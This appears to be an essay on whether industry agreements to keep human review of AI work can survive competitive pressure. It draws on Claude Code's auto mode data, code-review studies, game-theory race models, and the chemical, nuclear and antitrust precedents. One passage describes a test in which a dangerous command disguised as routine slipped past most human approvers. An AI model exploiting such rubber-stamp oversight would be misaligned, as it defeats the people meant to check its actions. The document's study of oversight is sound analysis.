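# Whether industry agreements to keep humans in charge of AI can survive competition

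## What these agreements limit, and why a firm might break one

Companies, professions and industry bodies have promised to leave certain decisions to people even where an AI system could make them sooner or more cheaply. A pact is such a promise shared by competitors, whether in a signed accord or a professional code. Keeping it places a burden on each of them, usually lost time. A firm defects when it breaks the pact, or stays outside it, to gain on those who keep it. It then avoids the burden while its rivals still bear it. Economists have long studied whether promises can last under that pressure.

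Some software companies' programmers use AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, such as editing files, running commands and sometimes deleting things. A company can require a programmer to approve each command, or it can let the agent keep working. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask for approval by default. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most plans to "auto mode", in which a second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and stops only those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that programmers submit for inclusion in a shared codebase. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions.

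These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and the customers who switched may already have been busier than the others. Still, a company that keeps the prompts has some reason to fear that a rival without them is getting ahead. Two Anthropic employees told Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, that almost everyone at the company works in auto mode.

### Four kinds of human authority

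Human authority here means a person's real power to approve, refuse, stop or direct what an AI system does, with the time and information to use that power. The permission prompt protects one form of this authority. Other forms place different burdens on a firm.

If an action requires approval, it can't happen until a person says yes. For example, an officer must approve a strike, or a doctor must approve an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Waiting for approval delays every action, which matters most where the machine is fastest.

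Requiring that a person be able to stop a system is a weaker demand than requiring approval. The system acts without asking, so oversight takes little effort when nothing goes wrong, but somebody must be watching and the system must be slow enough for the halt to come in time. Users of Claude Code seem to move from approving actions to stopping them as they gain experience. Anthropic studied millions of interactions and found that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer and also interrupted it more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports from the same study that new users put the agent on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

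A person who answers for a result puts their name to it. A lawyer who signs a brief, for example, is responsible to the court for it, no matter who or what drafted it. Signing doesn't slow the work down, but a careful signer spends hours checking it first, and a firm under pressure may cut that checking while still requiring the signature.

Directing AI development means that people decide which systems to build, what research to pursue and when to release the result. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, makes this power harder to keep. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) might get ahead of its rivals by leaving more research choices to its models. The 2026 proposal for pacing, a joint slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up, is mostly about the power to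 direct development.

People can lose all of these powers in practice while keeping them on paper. Under this nominal oversight, a human still signs off but the machine in effect decides. A firm can then break a pact while appearing to keep it, sometimes without anyone intending to. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of nominal oversight, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of those too. For a better test, Anthropic disguised a dangerous command as a routine request and showed it to 1,053 paid testers. It reports that they caught the command 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time once they had clicked through 50 or more prompts, while an automated classifier caught 89%.

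Paid testers may protect a study's computer less carefully than their own. But if the numbers are even roughly right, a pact under which "a human approves every action" would slow its members considerably and add very little safety. Anthropic concludes that the prompts should be removed. One could also conclude that people need fewer and better questions, with time to answer them. Either way, an outsider who inspects the log will see an approval next to each command but can't tell whether anybody read the command.

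### What a firm gains by reviewing less, and what it risks

Few companies share enough of their records for anyone to measure this temptation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one that did, a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, and the firm set no spending limit on the tools. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers adopted the tools at different times, the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. They measured how each developer's monthly output changed after adoption and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months.

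Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that rise reflects changes that affected everyone at the firm. After controlling for those changes, the researchers' main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. About 12% came immediately on adoption, and the rest built up over months of use.

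Human review did not keep pace with the volume of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews, with at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals, which had no comment, stayed at around half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but the records don't show which ones did. The firm judged its success by a target for merged pull requests, which did not measure any of these changes in review.

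The 1.46 is the effect of adopting AI as a whole, including the thinner review. It does not measure what a firm gives up by keeping human review, because nobody knows how much of the gain would have remained if the firm had kept reviewing as before. Keeping substantive review at 39% of a volume that had tripled would have required about three times as many such reviews from a pool of reviewers that had grown by half. The firm would have had to cut either its output or the reviewers' other work.

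He and colleagues also note that developers chose for themselves when to adopt, and that stricter statistical methods give a smaller effect at adoption, in one case indistinguishable from zero. They treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the firm was an unusually favourable site. They add that pull requests measure only activity, so the value of the added code remains unknown.

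The firm's coarser measures showed no harm from the thinner review. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly, and authors did not have to repair AI-written changes disproportionately often in the following two weeks. These measures miss slow-growing defects, outages and code that later engineers struggle to maintain.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI reviewers miss bugs. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and gave that pull request to AI reviewers without telling them it contained a bug. A reviewer got credit if the bug appeared among its top five comments. On open-source code, the best system found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Scores fell by up to 25.5%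 on one large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needs to know the project.

A firm that replaced its reviewers with this system would therefore let through about one in five of the bugs that its people now stop. It would also catch many that people miss, since the bugs found later had all got past whatever review the change received. The two groups of bugs come from separate samples, so the test doesn't show which effect is larger. The best score on open-source code rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between the models of February and July 2026, so firms have less to lose by dropping human review and are more tempted to do it.

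Some evidence from open-source projects suggests that human review does not steadily erode. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects merged over 50% of agent-written pull requests without review early in the study period, but about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agent-written pull requests were slightly less likely than human-written ones to introduce bugs, though the difference was statistically significant in only one quarter. Volunteer maintainers have no sales targets to meet, which may partly explain why they went back to reviewing.

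### A repeated game between two firms

A small model helps show when a pact between rivals can hold. Two firms sell the same service, and in every period, each either keeps human review or drops it. The payoffs are illustrative units of profit, with firm A's listed first in each pair.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 4, 15 |
| **A drops review** | 15, 4 | 7, 7 |

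If the game is played only once, each firm earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does. If B keeps review, A earns 15 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 7 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both firms drop review and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping it.

Firms meet again, though. Suppose each keeps review for as long as the other does, and drops it for good after a breach. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit that arrives next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and an impatient firm has a low d. Keeping the pact for ever is worth

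10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d).

A breach brings 15 once and 7 in every later period, which is worth

15 + 7d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives the condition for keeping the pact, 10 ≥ 15(1 − d) + 7d, which simplifies to d ≥ 5/8. A firm that breaks the pact earns 5 more at once and 3 less in every later period. At d = 5/8, the immediate gain equals the discounted value of the later losses.

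The threat behind the pact is credible because a firm that expects its rival to drop review does best by dropping it too. A high d makes the pact possible but does not guarantee it, because two firms that each expect the other to drop review will both do so, however patient they are.

So far we have assumed that B learns of A's breach before the next period begins. If B takes k periods to find out, A collects 15 in each of them before the payoff falls to 7, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 5/8. This means that a unit of profit when B discovers the breach must be worth at least five eighths of a unit when A commits it. For k = 2, d must be at least about 0.79, and for k = 4, about 0.89.

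An ordinary company can meet that condition fairly easily. At a discount rate of 10% a year, d is 0.91, and the pact would survive a breach that stays hidden for four years, but not five. A firm that doubts its market will last gives future profit much less weight. If there is also a one-in-four chance each year that the business collapses and all profit with it, d drops to 0.68, and the pact would survive a breach that stays hidden for one year, but not two.

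Nominal oversight makes k large, because a rival can see a product and perhaps a policy, but can hardly see whether engineers read what they approve. Even the policy can be in doubt. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a run of outages that internal documents partly linked to AI-assisted changes, would require senior engineers to sign off on such changes by junior colleagues. Rogelberg's *'Proceed with caution'* (2026) reports that Amazon denied having any such requirement and said that only one of the incidents it had discussed involved AI and that AI-written code had caused none of them. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud service, which the *Financial Times* blamed on Amazon's coding agent Kiro and Amazon blamed on human error. If reporters with internal emails and the company itself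 disagree about whether a sign-off rule exists, a competitor will have trouble finding out whether anyone obeys it.

If the defector's lead becomes permanent and the other assumptions stay the same, it earns 12 in every period after the breach, whatever the other firm does. The breach is then worth 15 + 12d/(1 − d), and keeping the pact would require d ≥ 5/3, which is impossible because d is less than 1. The defector earns more than 10 in every period, so a patient firm gains more from the breach than an impatient one. Patience can sustain the pact only if the lasting lead pays less than 10. If it paid 9, for example, a d of 5/6 would be enough.

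If a court or regulator adds an expected penalty of 6 per period to the original payoffs for any firm without human review, a lone defector earns 9, and two firms that both drop review earn 1 each. A firm then does better by keeping review whether its rival keeps it (10 against 9) or drops it (4 against 1), so the firms need no pact. The expected penalty must exceed 5, the most a firm can gain by dropping review, so a court that catches one breach in ten must award more than 50.

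Buyers can also impose a penalty by leaving a firm that drops review, but only while a rival still offers it. The loss of 6 therefore falls only on a firm that drops review alone. If both firms drop it, each still earns 7, and a firm that keeps it alone still earns 4. Each firm now does best by matching the other. Neither gains by dropping review alone, but either may drop it if it doesn't trust the other to keep it.

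Finally, a capable rival may never sign. If it is the only competitor and always drops review, a firm that keeps its promise earns 4 when it could earn 7 by dropping review too, and it has no future cooperation to lose. With several signatories and one outsider, the agreement gets harder to sustain as the outsider takes more business. If the outsider cuts the signatories' payoff from 10 to 8 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, the required d rises from 0.625 to 0.875. If their payoff falls to 7 or below, no d is high enough. The signatories could try to punish the outsider together, for instance by refusing to deal with it, but antitrust law may forbid that.

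### Conditions for cooperation, and the race model

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put the problem in general form when all three were at OpenAI. In their version a firm cooperates by holding its investment in safety at an acceptable level and defects by letting it fall. Let p be the chance, in the firm's own estimate, that the other firm will cooperate. Cooperating is rational when

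p × (both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (cooperates alone) > p × (defects alone) + (1 − p) × (both defect),

where each bracketed phrase after a multiplication sign stands for the firm's own payoff in that case. Five conditions favour cooperation, one for p and one for each payoff:

- High trust: the firm thinks it likely that the other will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth a lot.
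- Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little.
- Low advantage: defecting alone gains little.
- Shared downside: mutual defection is bad for both.

In the first table, defecting earns a firm more whatever its rival does, so no level of trust is enough to justify keeping review in a single round. In the version where buyers punish a lone defector, a firm should keep review if 10p + 4(1 − p) > 9p + 7(1 − p), where p is the chance it gives to its rival keeping review. This is true when p is above three quarters. The threshold falls to one half if a firm that keeps review alone earns 6 instead of 4, or if mutual defection earns each firm 5 instead of 7. A pact with no power to punish may therefore still help, if it raises each firm's confidence in the other above the threshold.

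Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and buyers keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making them bear more of the consequences of their failures. They expected those forces to be weaker for AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators need technical knowledge that is scarce outside the companies. They also thought that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since firms have a reputation to build and retaliation to fear. Very rapid progress would weaken that effect by making development more like a game the firms play once, which is close to the case of the permanent lead.

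Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme has limits, because cooperation comes in degrees, a company may defect without intending to, and the parties may disagree about what counts as a breach. The software firm in He and colleagues' study illustrates the first point. Its substantive reviews dwindled over months, and it would be hard to name the day on which human review stopped being real. Being first is also not always worth much, since later entrants can copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes. Where the later entrants' advantage dominates, the 15 in the table is too high and the pact is easier to keep. Askell and colleagues present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first firm has at least a moderate advantage.

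An earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes an extreme version of those scenarios, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

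When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so each team settles at that level of safety, or at full safety if the figure is 1 or more. More teams or more enmity lowers s. A higher μ raises it, because cutting safety then affects a team's chance of winning less, relative to skill.

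Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, and with two teams the risk also rises at each step as they know more. A leader that can see its rival's position cuts safety to stay ahead if the rival is close behind, but has no need to if it is far in front. Knowing nothing is always the safest case in the model, but the order of the other two can change when enmity is low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less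 likely to win a race with more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the probability of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

The model leaves out repetition, retaliation and any means of making a promise, so it describes the race that a pact would have to interrupt. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams that trust each other could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium. In their model, the danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is, whereas in the repeated game, a pact lasts longer the sooner its members can detect a breach. These results conflict less than they seem to, because members of a pact need to know whether a rival has kept its safeguards, not how capable it is. An outside inspector could in principle report on the safeguards without revealing the capability. In practice the two may be hard to separate, since an inspector who watches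 how a company reviews its AI's work will also learn how much work the AI can do.

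## Chemical makers and nuclear operators: two industries that policed themselves

American nuclear operators set out to police themselves after a disaster in 1979, and chemical makers did the same after another in 1984. The nuclear operators created an inspectorate that visited every member's plants, while the chemical makers let each company grade itself. Both pacts have run for decades, so researchers have had time to find out whether members kept their promises.

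### What chemical companies promised

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. An accident at a careless company therefore hurt careful companies too, and a careful company could not repair its reputation alone.

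The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes listed over 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning, but let each company choose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper.

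Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for this leniency was that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors may impose on one another. Another was that the board consisted of executives from chemical companies, who would have had to punish their peers.

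### How a polluter can shelter behind a common label

When nobody checks the members of a self-regulation scheme, membership is most valuable to companies with something to hide. If outsiders can't tell members apart, a heavy polluter that joins looks like the cleaner ones, and after an accident it can claim that it followed accepted practice. The scheme therefore attracts the firms that least deserve its good name, which economists call adverse selection. A member also pays the full cost of any improvement it makes but shares the gain in reputation with every other member. It may then do the paperwork and leave the plant as it is, which is a form of moral hazard. Nash notes that companies can also enjoy many of the advantages of a trade association's work without joining. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists all three problems as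 challenges for any such scheme.

King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen", which lasts only as long as outsiders cannot measure what members do. Outsiders could measure this in the chemical industry because larger US factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated the normal emissions of a facility of a given size in each branch of the industry. They then compared each facility's actual emissions with that estimate and tracked the difference from year to year.

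Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. So were large and well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose. From 1990 on, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of a company's yearly change was about 0.4. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the estimate still showed members improving more slowly, but it was no longer statistically significant. That stricter test had little data because it relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

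The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1989 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to cut non-members' emissions, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their early emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier than they were.

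Whatever leads companies to join Responsible Care may also affect how much they pollute, which can bias comparisons between members and non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used the characteristics of a firm's other plants, which could make the firm more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied. If local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership would become cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure would do nothing directly to clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. For the full sample, which included firms with only one plant, they relied partly on whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

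On this estimate, a member's plant emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than an equivalent plant whose owner had not joined. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back by nearly four years. The method fails if a company that learns to clean up one plant applies the lesson at its others. The size of the effect also seems to depend on how the analysis is done. An earlier draft with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an increase of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the model. Neither the draft nor the later version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

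The main evidence in the programme's favour is its effect on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which they still value at $180 million a year in avoided losses. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. Members seem to have kept their promise on accidents, which served their own interests, and neglected the one on emissions.

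### What outside certification added

The association first tried a mild remedy. From 1996, members could volunteer to have people from other companies review their management systems, and more than 60% did so, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations. The paper also describes a test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

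In 2002 the association decided to require companies to obtain outside certification from 2005 onwards and renew it every three years. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. He lists clear and impartial evaluation among the features that effective schemes share.

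*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants owned by members and non-members between 1996 and 2010 and found no effect of certification distinguishable from zero. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small effect.

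Two explanations seem plausible. US regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements by 2002, so certification may have required little that the law did not. The auditors also certified management practices, and a company can be excellent at setting goals and reviewing progress while it emits as much as before. Since 2024 members have had to report additional emissions data, according to *Measuring our progress to enhance our performance* by the American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called. What auditors check matters equally for AI companies, including those that accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord of 2026.

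### The nuclear operators' inspectorate

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. The institute inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. The teams report to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting, and the institute gives the plant a rating. In the 1980s the ratings ran from 1 (best) to 5.

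*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, describes a yearly closed meeting at which the institute's president showed the chief executives every utility's rating, by name. A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets them. The insurer also requires utilities to be members of the institute.

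The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, has the power to close a plant, but the institute does not. Rees calls the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

### Peach Bottom, from the first warning to new management

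Philadelphia Electric operated two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 Zack Pate, the institute's president, set out the plant's history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the regulator.

The institute's inspectors found clear evidence of decline in December 1984 and told the two top executives that supervision, standards and "culture" worried them. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate warned the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". According to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a local campaign group, he added that nothing would improve until the chief executive personally acknowledged the need for change. Managers were defensive at the exit meeting. Pate's private talk with the two executives in April 1986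 followed another operator error, this time with the control rods that regulate the reaction.

The regulator saw similar problems. In June 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors and criticised complacency among the staff. The company drew up two improvement programmes, and in October 1986 the institute raised its rating slightly, to 4. The company then reorganised its nuclear management.

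On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The commission later explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. The company's internal investigation produced allegations that essentially every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. The operators held licences and had the power to stop a reactor, but while asleep or inattentive they oversaw it in name only. Scheduled inspections are a poor way to find out what operators do when no inspector is there. Pate's letter records the institute's concern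 about the operators' attitudes well before the shutdown, but mentions no report of sleeping until afterwards.

Senior managers blamed the plant and its operators. In August they sent the commission a recovery plan without properly consulting a panel of industry advisers that the institute had formed at the chief executive's request. That month Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach had not changed. In September the commission's chairman, Lando Zech, blamed sloppy management and gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

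The institute inspected the plant again that month and rated it 5 again. When its team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show the institute its internal investigation, and shared it only after Pate insisted.

Pate's letter to the board committee followed on 11 January 1988. When Austin forwarded it on 29 January, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later. The chairman and chief executive, J. Lee Everett, retired in April, and his successor, Joseph Paquette, presented the recovery effort to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission approved a restart in April 1989.

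TMIA attributes both departures to the institute's criticism. That criticism probably mattered, because it gave the board an expert judgment that the fault lay with senior managers, whom the board could replace. But Austin resigned more than three years after the first warning and ten months after the plant closed. The company's spokesman put the total cost of the shutdown at $300 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) described its proposed fine of $1.25 million as its largest ever for a utility, but the fine was less than half of one per cent of that cost. Before the shutdown, ratings and private warnings had led to plans and a reorganisation but had not changed how the operators behaved.

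### Evidence against the nuclear scheme

People who lived near Peach Bottom could not see the ratings. Pennsylvania's governor spent months asking for information about the plant, and in September 1988 his administration ordered the company and the institute to release their files. The company appealed, and the state got access only through an agreement in February 1989. Secrecy may encourage staff to speak openly to inspectors, but it also means the public has to trust the industry's judgment of itself, and customers and investors cannot punish a utility for a bad rating.

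Rees argues that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His claim is hard to test with the methods researchers used on chemical plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries, almost all firms usually join self-regulation schemes at about the same time, which leaves no comparable outsiders. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so any improvement in safety may be due as much to the commission as to the institute.

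Serious failures continued. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither the institute nor the commission had caught it.

### Why nuclear operators had less reason to cheat

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute the different outcomes to the nuclear industry's smaller number of companies, its weaker competition and a regulator that could step in. Most utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in their own territories at prices that a state commission controlled, so a utility that spent less on training its operators might save money but would not take customers from its neighbours. A chemical company that spent less on pollution control could undercut a rival in the same market.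 In the repeated game between two firms, a utility therefore had less to gain by defecting than a chemical company did.

In each industry, companies had a shared reputation to protect, as the title of Rees's book suggests for the nuclear operators. King and Lenox note that a trade association can defend its members' reputation by influencing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem. This was probably harder for nuclear operators, since no publicity campaign could have explained away a second meltdown. Toxic emissions from chemical plants do their damage gradually, and the harm is often hard to trace to one company.

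The two industries differ in so many ways that this comparison alone can't show which difference mattered most. Peach Bottom does suggest that peer inspection needs a credible threat behind it. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that an outside check achieves little if it covers procedures but not results.

Frontier developers are few, as the nuclear operators were, but they compete for the same customers, as chemical companies do. That makes the institute's inspection method hard for them to copy. One utility could admit another's engineers because it had little commercial advantage to lose, but an AI company would be showing its rivals how it builds its products. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people with the independence to judge fairly and the expertise to know what to look for. In AI, many of the people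 with that expertise work for the companies they would have to inspect.

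## Engineers, dentists and carmakers: agreements that competition law struck down

Antitrust law, which helped keep the chemical association from punishing its members, can also strike down an agreement between competitors altogether. The US Supreme Court ruled against engineers and dentists who argued that their agreements protected the public. European regulators fined carmakers that had agreed on the size of the exhaust-cleaning fluid tanks in their diesel cars.

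### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US antitrust statute. Its Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". All three require an agreement between at least two parties, so a company that decides alone to keep a human reviewer, or to delay a product, does not break Section 1, even if its customers would have preferred something faster.

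The two firms in the repeated game could also match each other's conduct, as long as each only watched the other and decided for itself. Courts do not generally treat parallel behaviour as proof of an agreement. The legal risk begins when the firms exchange promises, because this brings the pact under the statute. Those promises are also the most useful part of the pact, since they give each firm confidence that the other will keep review.

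Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw most business contracts, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) and traced the solution to an English case of 1711, in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise was enforceable because a business is easier to sell if the buyer knows the seller won't open another one next door.

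Lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Courts judge the restraint and the project together. Two bakers who agreed not to compete, with no sale or other joint project, would not have this defence.

US courts examine an agreement between competitors less closely when its harm is more obvious. Under the per se rule, they condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without hearing the parties' justification. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. The challenger normally has to define the market and show that the parties have enough power in it to do harm. The parties can reply, for example, that the agreement lowers costs or makes possible a product that none of them could offer alone.

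The "quick look" is a shorter version of the rule of reason. It lets the challenger skip the market study when the harm is plain from the agreement's terms, and the parties must then justify the agreement. In 1999 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a Californian dental association's limits on advertising needed more than a quick look, because they might protect patients from misleading claims.

The Court said in the engineers' case that, even under the full rule of reason, judges must assess an agreement's effect on competition and must not ask whether competition is in the public interest. Congress has already decided that question, apart from the exceptions it has written into law.

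### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom worked as consultants. A section of its code of ethics, adopted in 1964, forbade them to give a client any figure that would let the client compare prices before choosing an engineer. Clients had to choose an engineer on background and reputation, then negotiate a fee with that engineer alone. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

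The trial court found that the society had policed this ban by contacting members and prospective clients, though the society claimed it had never enforced it. Engineers would have found it hard to break the ban secretly, since a bid is useless unless a client sees it. That made the ban much easier to monitor than a promise to review AI-written code carefully.

When the government sued in 1972, the society defended the ban on grounds of safety. It argued that engineers who had to compete on price would save on the testing and calculation that efficient designs require, and would specify wasteful structures instead. Clients would then pay more for the finished building, and some buildings might be dangerous. The worry was reasonable, because engineers' fees made up only about 5% of construction costs, while their work on a building's systems and equipment determined 50% to 80%. The worry about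 human review of AI is similar, in that competition may drive out careful work that buyers can't easily see.

The trial court never investigated whether bidding had led to unsafe buildings, because it thought the answer made no difference. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed. All eight justices who took part found a violation, and five of them joined the part of Justice Stevens's opinion that rejects the safety defence.

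Stevens pointed out that the ban could protect quality only by keeping fees higher than bidding would have made them, so the society's defence confirmed the harm to competition. He also wrote that the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, since buyers can choose among rival offers. A court that heard evidence about the dangers of competition in one industry would be reopening that judgment. He could not see where such exceptions would stop, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to persuade Congress, which had already partly exempted farm cooperatives, insurers and others from the Act.

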